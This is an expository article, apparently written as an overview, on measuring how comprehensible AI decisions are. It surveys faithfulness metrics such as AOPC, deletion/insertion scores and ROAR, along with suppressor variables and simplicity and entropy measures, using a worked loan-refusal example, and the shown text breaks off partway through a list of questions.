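# Measuring how comprehensible AI decisions are, and whether the measures can be standardised for audit and certification

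## What it means to measure whether an AI decision can be understood

Explainable AI is a field of research on methods that help people understand what an AI system decided and why. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past examples and can end up with millions of numerical settings that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers have built many tools to explain such systems and proposed dozens of ways to score the explanations. These scores now matter outside research because laws and buyers increasingly call for AI decisions that people can understand, and someone has to check whether people can understand them. To use a score for this, the checker must know what it measures, which is harder to settle than it sounds.

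Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a machine learning model predicts a high risk of default. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly this case to distinguish the people who might want to understand such a decision. The applicant wants to know what to change to get a better score next time, or wants grounds for a challenge. The loan officer has to enter the right data and pass on the result, usually under rules that senior staff wrote. The developer wants to understand the model well enough to improve it. The auditor comes later, and needs the bank either to have stored the original explanation or to be able to reproduce it exactly. An auditor may also want to submit altered applications to see how easily the decision would have changed. Tomsett and colleagues warn that such testing could be very costly if the model keeps updating itself, because it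 has to respond as it would have on the day of the decision.

These people's interests can also clash. The lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model very well will game it, so an explanation the applicant considers good may reveal more than the lender wants.

An explanation that suits one audience can be useless to another. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring, points out that developers can use the mathematical weights inside a model, but a customer who receives them cannot immediately understand them. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors may demand a formality that conflicts with the simplicity end users want. Even people with similar training disagree. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed rule-based explanations of credit decisions; one found them "hardly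 helpful", another "fairly intelligible", and one thought them "too difficult for a random bank consumer". The last remark is an expert's guess about what someone else would understand, as is much of the evidence in this field.

### Comprehensibility, explainability, interpretability

Comprehensibility is how well a given group of people can understand an AI decision from what they see of it. It depends on the system, the explanation and the reader, so a claim that a model is comprehensible is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. Explainability is how well a system, or tools added to it, can give reasons for its outputs. Interpretability is how well a person can follow a model's workings from the model itself. If a bank uses an unreadable model with a good explanation tool, the system has explainability but very little interpretability, and applicants may still not understand its decisions.

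Researchers do not consistently follow this usage or any other. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles with user studies and noted that researchers often treat explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency as interchangeable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it in terms the person can understand, which covers all three words. For Tomsett and colleagues, interpretability is what a particular person gains from the information and can use, which is close to comprehensibility as defined above. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, that explainability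 answers "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability answers "why". Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, use "comprehensibility" for a system's ability to present information in a human-understandable format, which makes it a property of the system rather than the reader.

*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field in its introduction. It uses explainability as the umbrella term, meaning the property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Because of this inconsistency, two vendors can each advertise an interpretability score but have measured different things, so anyone comparing the scores has to read the definitions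 first.

The words "a given" matter in the ISO/IEC definition, and Leue and colleagues specify what has to be given. They define an explanation as information that helps a representative of some target group understand some matter, in some context, with some goal. For the refused loan, the target group might be first-time borrowers, the matter this one refusal, the context a letter they read at home, and the goal deciding whether to apply again. If the target group were compliance lawyers instead, the same letter may get a very different score, even with the same model.

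### Kinds of explanation

In an invented example, a model gives an applicant a refusal probability of 0.80, and the bank refuses the loan. An explanation tool assigns an importance of 0.50 to the applicant's late payments, 0.30 to debt, 0.15 to income and 0.05 to the age of the account.

Such a set of numbers is called a feature attribution. Each input to the model (a "feature") gets a number for its importance to one output. LIME and SHAP are well-known tools for producing feature attributions. The four numbers here add up to 1, so it is natural to read them as shares. They are not probabilities, and you can't work out from them alone how far the 0.80 would fall if the late payments disappeared.

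A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain answer, for example that it rejects any applicant with three late payments and debts above half of yearly income. A counterfactual describes a small change that would have altered the outcome, such as "had your debt been lower, the bank would have approved the loan", but leaves out most of what the model took into account.

A language model can now write the reasons for a decision in ordinary sentences. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) has a language model judge an application and write to the applicant in a "polite, encouraging tone", giving the main reasons for a refusal and some doable steps. If the model's first decision was wrong, it has to diagnose the failure, decide again, and then write the message without indicating that there was an earlier decision. The message may be very clear to the applicant,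 but it omits part of how the decision was reached.

The remaining option is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short table of points or a small decision tree, so that it serves as its own explanation. Publishing a large model's parameters does not achieve this. According to ISO/IEC's 2025 draft specification, *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually considered intelligible, even when people have open access to it.

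All of these can be local, about one decision, or global, about how the model behaves in general. The applicant mostly needs the local kind, while an auditor looking for bias across thousands of refusals needs the global kind.

### Two links in the chain

To make a decision comprehensible, an explanation must accurately reflect the model's reasoning, and that accuracy must then carry over into human understanding (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*). There is a large literature on the first condition, faithfulness, which is also called correctness or fidelity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues write that the second is largely untested.

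Suppose that in the invented case the tool ranked the factors wrongly, and the model had actually relied most on debt. The applicant reads that late payments were the main problem, pays every bill on time for a year, and is refused again. The applicant understood the explanation, but it was false. Nobody would have questioned it, because late payments are such an ordinary reason to refuse a loan. Researchers use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. The opposite failure occurs when the attribution is right but the applicant misreads it, for example by taking the 0.50 beside "late payments" for a fifty per cent chance of approval.

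*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), makes the same distinction in different terms. An explanation is "meaningful" if its intended readers understand it, and has "explanation accuracy" if it correctly reflects how the system produced its output. The report also distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision was right. For example, if a model wrongly refuses credit to a creditworthy person, an explanation can still accurately describe how the model reached that decision.

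Improving one of the two links can weaken the other. Phillips and colleagues describe a neuroscience professor who gives a colleague every technical detail of a finding but gives an undergraduate a simplified version. Similarly, a full account of a credit model may be accurate but too detailed for the applicant to follow, while a short one leaves out factors that mattered. Improving the first link also does not reliably improve the second. Baer and colleagues gave 200 people explanations whose correctness had been fixed in advance, and asked them to predict a simulated AI's decisions. People did worse at 70% correctness than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. If this holds more widely, a vendor who raises a faithfulness score by a few points may not improve the reader's understanding.

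The definitions also leave a gap that someone drafting a certificate could miss, because an explanation in the ISO/IEC draft can express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification gives information sufficient to choose that decision, without assuming anything about what actually affected it. A bank could therefore send a letter giving adequate grounds for refusal, none of which affected the model's decision, and the letter would still be an explanation, although only a rationale would answer an applicant who asks why.

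### From a property to a number

Faithfulness is a property, meaning a quality one cares about, and a metric is a procedure that turns a property into a number. One property can have many metrics. One metric for faithfulness removes the features that an explanation named as important and records how far the model's score drops. Another keeps only those features and checks whether the score holds up. If the debt figure largely repeats what the late payments already show, an explanation that names only the late payments does badly on the first metric, because removing them barely moves the score, and well on the second, because keeping them is enough to maintain it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

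They argue that "be accurate" is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to show. The figures 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 could be meant to rank the features, to predict how the score would move if each feature changed, or just to identify the two main reasons. Each reading needs its own test, and an attribution might pass one and fail another.

Any metric can also be judged on its reliability and validity. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results when someone repeats it or when others apply it, and valid if it measures the property its users say it measures. Counting the words in a refusal letter is highly reliable, since everybody gets the same total, but it is a poor measure of whether the applicant understood the letter. At best, the count is an indicator, a number that serves as evidence about a property it does not measure directly.

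Reliability is the easier of the two to demonstrate, but Shanklin and colleagues rightly insist that it does not settle what to measure, which has to be decided first. Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send after refusing credit, giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing those reasons. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would have approved, divides the difference in score among groups of related features, and names the groups with the largest shares. The procedure gives the same reasons whenever it is run with the same profile, but it can give different reasons if the profile changes. The official interpretation of the US rule offers two benchmarks for a simpler method, the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark and the average among all applicants.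 In the invented case, late payments might stand out against the first group and debt against the second. Choosing between these comparisons requires going back to the purpose of the notice and what the rules require it to disclose, because repeating the calculation cannot show which one is right.

Physical measurement has further requirements, including a fully specified measurand (the quantity to be measured), calibration and a stated uncertainty. Most comprehensibility metrics have not yet been shown to be valid.

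### Three levels of evaluation

The usual way of sorting the metrics comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In 2017 they objected that researchers judged interpretability on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis, declaring a type of model interpretable and then optimising within that type. They proposed instead three levels of evaluation, which differ in how closely each reflects real people doing real tasks.

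Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A computer calculates a proxy, such as the number of features in an explanation or the drop in score when those features are removed. This costs little money and needs no ethics approval. Baer and colleagues still use the three-way division in 2026, and they report that the field relies mostly on functionally-grounded evaluation, with user studies much less common.

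Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people rather than specialists, a simplified task. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the loan, they might see the applicant's file and the four importance figures and say whether the model would refuse. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change to get a different result. A third design asks people to choose the better of two explanations. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) uses this design with 32 loan scenarios, asking participants which piece of feedback would be more useful to the customer. This shows which feedback participants prefer but does not test whether they understood the decision, and the participants are not the customers receiving the feedback.

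Application-grounded evaluation uses real tasks and the people who normally do them. For example, loan officers would work through cases with and without the explanations, and the researcher would count how many of the model's errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a collection of loan-discrimination cases in which the system's output has to help a lawyer. They also wanted a demanding baseline, which was how much an explanation written by a human helps with the same task. Of the three kinds of evaluation, this one gives the strongest evidence and is the most expensive, and each result applies only to the application tested.

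Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the level of evaluation that uses only computation was most appropriate for types of model, or proxies, that had already been validated, for instance in experiments with people. They listed the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem. A bank that scores its refusal letters only by computation is relying on someone else having validated its proxy for readers like its own applicants.

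## Metrics for whether an explanation matches the model

Most faithfulness metrics are based on the removal test, in which a tester removes the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the output changes. But a model that takes four numbers can't run on three, so the tester has to replace any removed number with another, and this substitution causes much of the trouble with these metrics.

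### Removing inputs in order of importance

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the procedure for images. A heatmap, which is a feature attribution for a picture, gives each small region an importance. The tester replaces the regions with random pixel values one at a time, starting with the most important and leaving earlier replacements in place, and records the model's score for its original answer after each replacement. The faster the score falls, the better the heatmap. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares of nine by nine pixels, about 15.7% of each picture. They repeated this ten times to even out the randomness, and compared the result with replacing squares in a random order.

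They summarised the fall in a single number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = [ (f(x₀) − f(x₀)) + (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x₀) − f(x_L)) ] / (L + 1)

Here f is the model's score, x₀ is the original input, x₁ is the input after one removal, and L is the number of removals. AOPC is the average drop in score, counting the starting point as a drop of zero. To score a method on a dataset, the tester averages AOPC over all the inputs.

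In the invented loan case, the explanation ranked late payments first, then debt, income and account age. A tester could replace these values one after another with the average for all applicants, then repeat the test with zeros.

| Inputs replaced so far | Output with averages | Output with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Late payments | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Late payments, debt | 0.35 | 0.60 |
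| Late payments, debt, income | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| All four | 0.28 | 0.28 |

With averages, the drops from 0.80 are 0, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.52. They add up to 1.77, and dividing by five gives an AOPC of 0.354. With zeros, the drops are 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.52, which add up to 1.27 and give 0.254. The model, the applicant and the explanation are the same in both tests. If a certificate required an AOPC of at least 0.30, the bank would pass with averages and fail with zeros.

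The zeros also produce odd results. A spotless payment record lowers the predicted risk less than an average one does, and having no income lowers it by a further 0.25. A loan officer would find both absurd, but a model can easily behave this way on a file unlike any in its training data. Part of the score then reflects how the model handles unusual files, which has little to do with why it refused this application.

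Deletion and insertion scores are closely related to AOPC. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the deletion score as the area under the falling curve, so lower is better. If straight lines join the points, the loan explanation gets about 0.42 when features are replaced with averages and 0.55 when they are replaced with zeros. For insertion, the tester starts with every feature replaced and restores the most important ones first. The model's score should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

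The two tests use different intermediate inputs. After one step, deletion has removed only the late payments from the loan file, leaving the applicant's real debt, income and account age, while insertion has restored only the late payments. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are sufficient to produce the answer along that path, but not that the model needed them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score.

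In *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different replacement value for each test. For insertion they started from a blurred picture, because the model may classify an oval patch on a plain grey canvas as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good model can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour for both tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in *RISE*.

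All these scores depend only on the order of the features. The importance of late payments could be 0.90 instead of 0.50 and nothing would change, as long as late payments stayed first. The faithfulness correlation uses the numbers themselves. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined it as follows:

faithfulness = correlation, over groups S, between (the sum of φᵢ for all i in S) and (f(x) − f(x with S replaced))

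In this formula, φᵢ is the importance of feature i, and S is a group of features of a fixed size. For the loan, the tester could take every pair. The explanation gives late payments and debt a combined importance of 0.80, late payments and income 0.65, late payments and account age 0.55, debt and income 0.45, debt and account age 0.35, and income and account age 0.20. If replacing the features in each pair with their averages lowers the output by 0.45, 0.36, 0.31, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08, in the same order, the correlation between the two lists is about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

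Halving all six drops would leave the correlation at 0.98, because it measures only how closely the two lists rise and fall together. Explanation infidelity, one of eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare, also penalises attributions that have the right proportions but the wrong size. It measures the squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the actual change.

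An image has too many groups of pixels to test them all, so *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* samples 100 random groups, each containing 7,526 values, or about 5% of the image. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may give an inaccurate estimate, which is one reason to ask how repeatable such scores are.

### Unnatural inputs and stand-ins

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the replacement value matters. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, then repeated the test with other replacements, including random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on which replacement was used, so a vendor could choose a replacement that favours its own method.

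They also proved that this happens with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Setting an input to zero removes its weight times its value from the total, so methods that rank inputs by that product get the best deletion scores. If the tester adds random noise instead, the size of the change in the output depends only on the weight, so methods that rank inputs by weight alone do best. Both kinds of method show something true about the model, and the tester's choice of replacement determines which one looks more faithful.

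Insertion rankings were much steadier in the same experiments, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the score accumulated while the pictures were still far from natural. A method therefore scores well if the first few pixels it restores move the picture towards something the model can recognise.

Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes information and keeps the picture natural. No existing replacement did both, and those that were better at one tended to be worse at the other. Inpainting, in which a second model fills the gap with plausible content, did not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each model, an image that leaves its second-to-last layer at zero. This improves the trade-off but would be awkward in a standard, because two banks with different models would use different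 replacement values.

Removing a feature from a loan application presents the same dilemma. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two ways of filling in the missing feature. The tester can use a reference value that ignores the other features, or a value predicted from them. The two methods agree only if the features are independent. The first can create an unrealistic applicant, with a terrible payment record but little debt. The second avoids such applicants, but if late payments predict debt well, the filled-in debt will be close to the real figure and the model's output will barely change. The tester would then conclude that debt did not matter, even if the model relied on it heavily.

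Plain removal also works poorly when inputs are correlated, as when debt repeats what late payments already show. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova want researchers who propose a metric to fill in a standard form with its assumptions and known failures. Their sample form, for the deletion score, lists correlated features as a failure case. It also describes how an explanation method can cheat by selecting whichever pixels make the picture look strangest when masked, so that the model's confidence drops because of the strangeness.

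### Retraining and other repairs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to deal with unnatural inputs by training new models on them. Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest importance, with the average colour.
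3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and repeat with larger shares.

If an attribution method finds the pixels that matter, removing them should sharply reduce the model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues used a control experiment to show why researchers should retrain the model on the altered images before measuring its accuracy. When they replaced 90% of the pixels at random, the original model's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained model reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images. With retraining, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

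A second experiment used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and a deliberately wrong ranking that put the uninformative ones first. When inputs were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy fell only after all 12 uninformative inputs (75% of the total) were gone and informative ones were being removed.

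ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each. ROAR also tests a different model from the one that made the decisions, which is a serious drawback for an auditor who wants to know why a particular bank's model refused an applicant. If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

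Later methods try to avoid the retraining. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), ROAD (remove and debias) fills the gaps with estimated values instead. Its developers had noticed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer, as a bird-shaped hole would reveal a bird. F-Fidelity and GOAR also aim to protect the test against unnatural inputs. The paper's own test regenerates the input without the content in question and uses random deletion of the same amount as a check.

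Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring finished attribution maps improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Blurring uses only the map, so these scores improved without any new information about the model.

The shape of the removed area seems to explain this. When half of each bird photograph was removed, retrained models reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random, and 28% if they formed one random rectangle. Neither pattern depends on the model. Scattered gaps leave some pixels in every part of the image, while a solid block can hide the whole bird. Blurring an attribution map makes it more block-like.

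Song and colleagues also give a small proof that an explanation method can get a better ROAR score by ignoring the model. In their example, there are two inputs and the correct answer always equals the first. A method that always selects the first input scores better than one that selects whichever input the model relies on. ROAR deals with much of the problem of unnatural inputs, but a good score is still weak evidence that an attribution reflects the model.

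### Comparing an attribution with a planted answer

Localisation metrics check whether an attribution points to a place marked in advance as correct, without removing any of the input. In the pointing game, which Petsiuk and colleagues used alongside deletion and insertion, a person draws a box around each object in a picture. An attribution scores a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the box, and the final score is the proportion of hits.

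They had little faith in it. Their example is a photograph of a car on a road. If the model recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful attribution highlights the road and is scored as a miss. Samek and colleagues had made the same point three years earlier, noting that a heatmap is not a segmentation mask (an outline of the object).

Researchers can strengthen the test by building the data themselves. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of small synthetic images that contain noise and a planted shape. In the simplest version, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. The paper also used brain scans with artificial lesions. The makers of the images know exactly which pixels carry information about the class, so planted data might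 also serve as a calibration reference.

Even so, a trained model may not use every feature planted in the benchmark's images. It could solve the simplest version by detecting only the T and treating its absence as an L. An attribution that ignored the L would then be faithful but could score lower for missing it. A model may also use pixels outside the planted shape. In another version of the benchmark, the noise is smooth, so a background pixel shares some of its noise with pixels in the shape. A model can use the background to estimate that noise and subtract it. An attribution that highlights the background is then correct about the model, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

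### Inputs that help without being informative

A suppressor variable is an input that has no statistical association with the thing to predict, but improves the prediction by cancelling something irrelevant in another input. For example, when someone weighs flour in a bowl, the bowl's weight is unrelated to the amount of flour, but subtracting it from the total gives the weight of the flour.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use suppressors to attack both attribution methods and the metrics that score them. All seven researchers list Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, as an affiliation, and their complaint is one that a metrologist would make: the field has not defined what a correct explanation is. They propose a minimum condition, the statistical association property. A method has this property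 if it gives importance only to features that have a statistical association with the target, which is the real outcome the model tries to predict. For a feature xⱼ with importance eⱼ and a target y:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

The arrow points only one way, so a method could overlook some informative features and still have the property.

In Example B, the simpler of Haufe and colleagues' two examples, the first input is X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and X₂ is independent of it. The best linear model adds the two inputs with weights of 1 and 1, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2 and the sum is 1. If X₂ is 10, then X₁ is −9 and the sum is still 1. The model gives X₂ as much weight as X₁, yet its output is statistically independent of X₂. Haufe and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that saying a model "uses" a feature has a clear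 meaning.

Example A is closer to ordinary data. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is the target plus noise, and the second is only noise:

X₁ = Y + H₁, X₂ = H₂

The noise terms H₁ and H₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation c. The best guess at H₁ from X₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)·X₂, so the best linear model subtracts that amount from X₁. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives

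w₁ = α, w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c·s₁/s₂ is about 1.01, so the informative input gets a weight of about 0.70 and the uninformative one about −0.71. Anyone who reads the size of a weight as importance would conclude that the input with no information about the target matters slightly more.

The model is right to use X₂, because subtracting the shared noise cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288, which raises accuracy from about 87% to about 97%. Removal metrics don't detect the problem for the same reason. If a tester replaces X₂ with its average, accuracy falls back to 87%, so an attribution that marks X₂ as important looks faithful. Retraining doesn't help, because a new model without X₂ would also reach only 87%. The metrics still rank X₁ first here, because removing it reduces the model to guessing. But in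 a model with many inputs, a suppressor could easily outrank inputs that carry a little information of their own.

Haufe and colleagues list several methods that give importance to suppressors. For Shapley values, the result may depend on how the calculation treats missing features.

| Method | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes as each input changes |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a reference input to the real one |
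| LRP and DTD | Shares of the output, passed back through the layers of a neural network |
| LIME | The weights of a simple model fitted around one decision |
| Shapley values and SHAP (two versions) | Each feature's average effect when features join in every possible order |
| Permutation feature importance | The loss of accuracy after shuffling one feature among the cases |
| Partial dependence plot | The average output as one feature varies |
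| Counterfactuals | A small change to the input that would alter the outcome |
| Pixel flipping | The drop in output as pixels go, which is the removal metric itself |

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-input problem of this kind and showed that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor some importance. Simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gave the same result for several methods, including Anchors, which explains decisions with rules. The 2021 paper notes that the effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, so a typical credit model may not be as extreme as Example A.

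Simple models are not exempt. The models in both examples are linear, with two weights that anyone can read, and the weights still mislead.

### Describing the model or the world

The obvious reply is that an attribution describes the model. In Example A the model multiplies X₂ by −0.71, so an explanation that left out X₂ would miss part of the calculation. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) provides a basis for this reply by treating an explanation as a statistic of a function, just as an average is a statistic of a dataset. On this view an attribution summarises what the function does, whether or not X₂ has any connection with the real outcome.

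US rules on refusal notices seem to support the reply too. Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A factor the model scored can meet that description even if it is a suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues accept that some people need to know only which inputs a model uses. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs, for example, has to know that the model uses X₂. Haufe and colleagues argue, however, that most of the purposes people have in mind for explanations require more. These purposes are checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries, and finding out what to change in the world. All three assume that an important feature has some connection with the target, which an attribution based on the model alone can't guarantee.

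The loan case shows how a true statement about the model can mislead. Suppose the age of an account has no connection with default, but older accounts have had more time to collect late payments. A good model would use the age to put the number of late payments in proportion. An applicant who reads that a young account counted against them will probably think the bank considers new customers risky, which is false. An auditor can make a similar mistake with a protected attribute such as sex. A high importance may mean that the model exploits the attribute to predict the outcome, or that it uses the attribute to remove irrelevant differences from another input. (A rule against any use of the attribute would catch both.)

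Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attributions mostly lack a clear interpretation, because methods that are all meant to show which features are important give very different results. Counterfactuals are better in this respect because they have a definite meaning: they show what would have to change to get a different output. Saying that a method describes the model is therefore a good defence only if its developers have specified which fact about the model it describes.

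Gjølbye and colleagues offer a partial fix called PatternLocal. It first fits a simple linear model around one decision, as LIME does. It then measures how strongly each input covaries with that model's output among similar cases in the training data. In Example A, X₁ contributes 0.70 × 0.506, or about 0.354, to the covariance for X₂, and X₂ itself contributes −0.71 × 0.5, or −0.355. These cancel to within rounding, so X₂ gets an importance of zero.

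PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods on XAI-TRIS, but it needs representative training data with enough cases similar to the one being explained. The researchers also tuned every method on images where the correct explanation was known, and a bank does not have known correct explanations for its own files. Haufe and colleagues say that benchmarks like this are good at exposing failures but cannot cover every real setting.

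The repair also sharpens the disagreement between the statistical association property and explanation infidelity. An importance of zero for X₂ satisfies the property, but explanation infidelity would penalise it because it wrongly predicts how the output changes when a tester changes X₂ and leaves X₁ alone. An importance of −0.71 predicts that change correctly but violates the property. A bank could reasonably use the second kind of attribution to list the factors its model scored, but it would need other evidence, about both the data and the model, before telling an applicant or an auditor what part a factor played.

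## Metrics for simplicity, stability and coverage

An accurate attribution can list four hundred inputs, which is too many for a loan applicant to read. Researchers have therefore also proposed metrics for how simple an explanation is, how much it changes when the input changes slightly, and how many of a reader's likely questions it covers. A computer can calculate all of these metrics without testing the explanation on readers.

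### Counting the parts

The simplest metrics are counts. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, list the usual ones: the number of rules in a rule set, the depth of a decision tree, and the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. These counts are easy to compute and highly reliable. They can also show when a model that most researchers would call transparent is too large to follow. For example, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, trained a decision tree that had 64,337 nodes.

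Turning a count into a requirement means setting a limit. Islam and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller for the claim that people can usually process seven pieces of information at a time, plus or minus two. Miller's 1956 article, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, discussed two kinds of experiment. In one, people identified single tones by pitch and began to make mistakes once there were more than about six tones to tell apart. In the other, people repeated a list of digits or words straight after hearing it and could repeat about seven items. Miller also noted that the memory limit applies to "chunks", meaning familiar units, so someone who groups letters into words can remember many more letters.

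Neither experiment tested understanding. An applicant can reread a letter, and the reasons in it are related to each other, unlike random digits. The size of a chunk also depends on the reader. "Debt-to-income ratio" is one chunk to a loan officer and probably several to a first-time borrower.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites a figure that seems more relevant, from research showing that people can typically handle four or five interacting variables. The paper adds that the number of possible values matters. Four yes-or-no features have 16 combinations, while four features with five levels each have 625, so a limit of "at most five reasons" would allow explanations of very different difficulty.

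Islam and colleagues combine such counts into a score:

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

Here Nᵢ is the number of inputs to the model, Nₒ is the number of pieces in the explanation, I is the strength of the interaction between them (from 0 to 1), and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and I is 0.2. A letter giving all four reasons for the refused loan scores (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.43. A letter giving only the age of the account scores (0.25 + 1 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.68, although that was the least important of the four reasons. A longer letter might also give, for each reason, the figure the bank held and the figure that would have been good enough. That letter would be more useful to most applicants, but it would score no higher than 0.43.

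### Entropy

A count treats an importance of 0.50 and one of 0.05 as equal. Bhatt and colleagues proposed a measure of complexity that takes the difference into account. As *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes it, the tester works out each feature's share of the total attribution, p, and calculates the Shannon entropy of the shares:

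H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

For shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the four terms are about 0.35, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.15, so H is about 1.14 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). H ranges from 0, when one feature has all the importance, to ln 4, about 1.39, when all four have equal shares. Raising e to the power of H gives an effective number of features, here about 3.1 out of 4.

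Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares but not on which features they belong to. If the tool gave 0.50 to the account's age and 0.05 to late payments, the entropy would still be 1.14. If it gave everything to the account's age, the explanation would get the best score, 0. If the model relied on all four inputs equally, a faithful attribution would get the worst score.

The result also depends on how the bank divides its data into inputs. Suppose it splits late payments into those on cards and those on loans, with 0.25 each. The entropy rises to about 1.49 and the effective number of inputs to 4.4, though the applicant has hardly anything more to understand. Two banks that give applicants the same reasons could therefore get different scores.

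The case for such metrics rests on the assumption that readers struggle to understand explanations with too many features. *NoiseGrad* (2021), which measures sparseness for a similar purpose, says only that such an explanation "may be too difficult for the user to understand".

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, defined interpretability without counting parts. For them, one type of model is more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer a given question about its decisions. They studied models with yes-or-no inputs and asked three main questions, which in the loan case would be:

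- What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change for the bank to approve the loan?
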